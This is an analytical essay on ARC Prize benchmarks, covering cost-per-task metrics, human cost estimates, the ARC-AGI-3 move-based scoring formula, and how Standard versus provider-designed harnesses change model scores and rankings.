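Cost per task also leaves out training. ARC Prize's verification rules cap what a submission spends while answering, but set no limit on the computing or money spent on training. Leaving out training is reasonable for a general-purpose model, because its training serves millions of users and the ARC test is a tiny part of its use, but it is harder to defend for a system built only to solve ARC puzzles. NVARC's entry relied heavily on synthetic puzzles generated for training, and the $0.20 per task does not include that work.

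In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, using one consumer graphics card for an hour and a half. The model scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and the 67 cents covered all of its training. On the leaderboard, OpenAI's released o3 had a comparable score at low effort, but its listed cost excludes what OpenAI spent to create it. Neither figure counts human labour. Case and Danger's solver had no training cost, but they supplied knowledge by writing its pattern-matching rules, and Chollet's 2019 definition would count that knowledge among the priors.

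### What a person costs

ARC Prize chose dollars so that it could compare AI with people, but the cost of human work is especially hard to measure. It paid participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved, which it reports as $17 a task. Much of that was the cost of getting people to attend, and only 70% of those who registered came. ARC Prize thinks the true cost of human work is probably $2 to $5 a task.

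Poetiq's system scored 54% at $31 a task, while an average person scored 60%. The system cost about twice as much as a person at the price ARC Prize actually paid people, or up to 15 times as much at the price it considers realistic.

The cost of the panel's 100% score is even harder to determine. Between two and ten people tried each task, and ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved, which guaranteed the panel's perfect score. The launch table lists $17 for both the panel and the average person. If $17 is the cost of one person's attempt, the panel cost several times more.

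ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two more estimates of human cost, both for the games in ARC-AGI-3. The first is based on pay. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session and tried about nine games, which comes to $12.78 per game before bonuses of $5 for each game completed. The second counts only the energy used by the brain, which is about 20 watts. A session therefore takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, worth $0.006 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents per game. The first estimate is about 19,000 times the second for the same people playing the same games.

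ARC Prize's dollar figure for AI is a retail price, which has to help pay for chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity. A human wage is a better match for that price than brain energy is, because both the wage and the price are what a buyer pays to get the task done. ARC Prize calls brain energy the closer comparison, but brain energy should be compared with the electricity that the AI's chips use, which ARC Prize does not report.

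### Tokens, time and energy

Token counts are unaffected by price changes and work well for comparing two runs of the same model. They work less well across models, because a large model does far more computation per token than a small one. They can't be used for people or for Case and Danger's solver, which uses no language model.

Time can be measured for any solver, but it depends on how much hardware runs in parallel. CompressARC, a tiny network whose paper won a prize in the 2025 contest, takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. The large o3 run took under 14 minutes per puzzle but used vastly more computation.

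Energy comes closest to a physical measure of the work done, and it also applies to both people and machines. But outsiders cannot measure how much energy a company's servers use, and an old model would look more efficient on newer chips even if the model itself had not changed.

Starting with cost was practical because ARC Prize can calculate a dollar figure for any commercial model from public prices, and for people from what it paid them. Dollar figures are most informative for comparing runs of the same model at the same prices, such as Gemini 3 Pro with and without Poetiq's harness. They are less informative for comparing models from different companies or years, and least informative for comparing people with machines, which is the comparison ARC Prize chose them for. For the public tasks, ARC Prize also publishes each model's answers, running times and costs, so researchers can examine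 more than the dollar figure.

None of these measures captures how much experience a solver needs, which is the most important factor in Chollet's definition of intelligence. There is little to measure on grid puzzles because every solver gets the same few demonstration pairs. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, players gather information by making moves, which ARC Prize can count.

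## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: one model, two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with short computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are some or all of five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

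Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine the rules learned so far. The benchmark has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it.

### Counting moves

The score depends on how many moves a system needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of moves that a typical person needed, counting only people who finished the level. It divides this number, h, by the number of moves the AI system made, a. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the level score as

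min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

A system that makes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that makes ten times as many scores 1%. The 1.15 limits how much a lucky shortcut can raise the score. As printed, the formula squares this limit too, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If a system completes the first k of a game's n levels, its game score is the weighted average of its level scores, with zero for unfinished levels, but never more than

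(1 + 2 + … + k) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

The overall score is the average over all games. If a system matches the human baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game but fails the last, it scores 10/15, or 67%, for that game. If it makes twice as many moves on those four levels, it scores 17%. ARC Prize stops a run once the system has made five times as many moves as the human baseline on a level. This cutoff affects scores very little, because finishing the level at that point would earn only 4% of its credit.

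OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The 100% baseline leaves out people who failed a level, and those people also lose the points for the later levels, which have the most weight.

The move count measures a system's experience with the game, which dollar figures leave out. It includes only moves made in the game, so a system can reason for hours or simulate the game in code between moves without lowering its score. Cost therefore still matters, and ARC Prize still plots it beside the score.

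### One interface for every model

At launch, every model on the official leaderboard received the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt contained instructions to win the game and reply with the next move. It also included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so a model could write notes for later turns. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

ARC Prize wanted to compare companies' models on equal terms. It also wanted to keep harness designers' skill out of the score, since a designer who knows the games can write strategies into the harness. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

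ARC Prize also hired researchers to build general harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on all 25. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games, and that the interface was not what limited the models. The second conclusion is weaker, because winning a game with extra software does not rule out that the plain interface limits the model. OpenAI soon found evidence that it did.

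### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it had beaten the much longer game *Pokémon FireRed*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had used AI coding agents to compare earlier models' recorded reasoning with a winning strategy for each game. Inspired by that analysis, OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and traced much of the model's confusion to the harness.

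After each move, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model keeps its reasoning. When a conversation grows too long, these products use compaction, which replaces old material with a summary.

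OpenAI ran the 25 public games with both features switched on. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the leaderboard.

OpenAI ran this test itself and gave no separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Its version also set the memory limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters. OpenAI says the two limits are similar because most of the text is grids, which use about one token per character.

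The Decoder reported OpenAI's result as a claim to have beaten Claude Opus 5. It also reported ARC Prize's reply that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Opus 5's official score of 30.2% came from the semi-private games and the official harness, so comparing it with Sol's 38.3% means comparing scores from different games and different harnesses.

The choice of games affects the score. Under the same harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. This fits the ARC-AGI-3 paper, which describes the semi-private games as harder, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder.

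### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results. The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. These are the scores and total costs on the semi-private games:

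| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

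Every Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less than every Standard run. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. With o3 and with Poetiq's harness, by contrast, a higher score had cost more money.

More effort also tended to make the runs cheaper. With the adapter, the cost fell with each increase in effort from none to max. A likely explanation is that a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and each move costs money.

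The scores do not rise steadily with effort. With the adapter, high effort scored 1.3 points above max effort, which is less than the 1.8 points that a single one of the 55 games can contribute at most. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The drop from 35.2% at no effort to 17.5% at low effort on Standard equals almost ten games and is harder to dismiss. ARC Prize does not explain it. One possible explanation is that with reasoning switched off, the model works through the game in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while at low effort it does this in hidden reasoning, which is not kept.

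The adapter runs took less than a third of the time overall. ARC Prize also compared token use on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, and the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. This comparison covers only about a third of the 480 combinations (80 public and semi-private games at six effort levels), and it leaves out every combination that Astra failed with Standard.

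With the adapter at max effort, Astra made fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In one respect, these runs are fairer to compare with human play than the Standard runs, because people also remember their thinking from one move to the next.

All 12 runs exceeded the foundation's $10,000 spending cap. Together they cost about $358,500 at retail prices. ARC Prize's post on Astra gives no reason for the exception, and both the testing policy and the leaderboard notes still state the cap.

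The ARC-AGI-3 paper put the cost of a full evaluation at tens of thousands of dollars and gave this as the reason for limiting the number of moves. Later, in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.8 had gone over $10,000 while scoring 1.5%, and announced a hard maximum cost per game. Dividing $10,000 equally among 55 games would allow $182 for each, but Astra's cheapest run averaged $315 per game. If ARC Prize had enforced its cap, the leaderboard would have had no complete result for Astra. ARC Prize had excluded o3's large run for breaking the same rule.

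### What the test should measure

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the memory features its maker built for it. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, because the interface provides all the information needed.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures settings along with the model, and recommends testing with the settings its own products use. Those settings are closer to what customers get, and OpenAI trained the model to work with them. But each company then uses its own memory system, so a higher score may reflect better memory software more than a better model.

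Whether a feature counts as part of the model or the harness also depends on how a company designs its service. Retained reasoning and compaction counted as part of the harness because ARC Prize had to switch them on, but they would probably have counted as part of the model if OpenAI had made them automatic for every caller.

Builders of custom harnesses go further and try to improve the whole system. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. The same model, Sol, scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

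Schema's score is self-reported. The team first ran Sol at xhigh effort, then reran every game that scored below 80 at max effort and kept the higher score. Choosing which games to rerun required knowing their scores, so the result is "oracle-assisted" as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses the term. The games were also public, so Schema's designers could study them. The result shows that Sol could play these games well with the right support, but it is weak evidence of how the system would do on unseen games.

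Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The two results are on different scales, because a system that clears every level can still score well below 100% if it uses too many moves. They probably also come from different games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the 30.2% as a verified score, and says the model was tested only at high effort because testing time was short. *Schema* (2026) explains that outside researchers normally have access only to the public games.

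Strands Agents is a toolkit for building AI agents. Its team's *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says the result came from the same minimal harness that developers use in their products. If that harness contained nothing tailored to the games, the result would weaken ARC Prize's objection that high-scoring harnesses rely on game-specific help.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a custom harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. In a maze-like game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

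### Does the harness change the ranking?

OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many news reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own coverage did too. But Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from Standard. With the Standard harness and max effort for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Astra's score is still eight times Sol's, but 37 points of the apparent 92-point gain came from changing Astra's harness.

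Readers can easily make the same mistake with ARC Prize's own list of results. It shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column without naming the harness, even though the foundation had promised to label each result clearly.

By December 2026, scores with both harnesses were available for leading models from three companies:

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
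| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The higher scores match ARC Prize's list. The Standard scores come from Faisal's news report, which also identifies the higher GPT and Gemini scores as Provider Adapter results. Fable's 97.7% is presumably also a Provider Adapter result, since its Standard score is much lower.

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the adapter, and Fable 5.2 ranks first on Standard. The reversal is less dramatic than it looks because the three adapter scores span only 2.5 points, worth less than two games, on a scale that ends at 100%. Single runs cannot reliably rank models that close together. On Standard, Fable leads Astra by 11 points, or about six games, and Gemini is another 20 points behind. The Standard harness therefore still separates these models, while the adapter results show little more than that all three can now play the games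 very well.

The models also depend on their adapters to very different degrees. Without them, Gemini lost 48 points, Astra 30 and Fable 17. Fable may be better at writing down what it will need later, or its training may have been closer to the Standard conditions, but the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

For a customer who can use the memory features, the three models are nearly tied on this test, so price would be a sensible way to choose between them. However, neither ARC Prize's list nor Faisal's report includes the cost of these runs.
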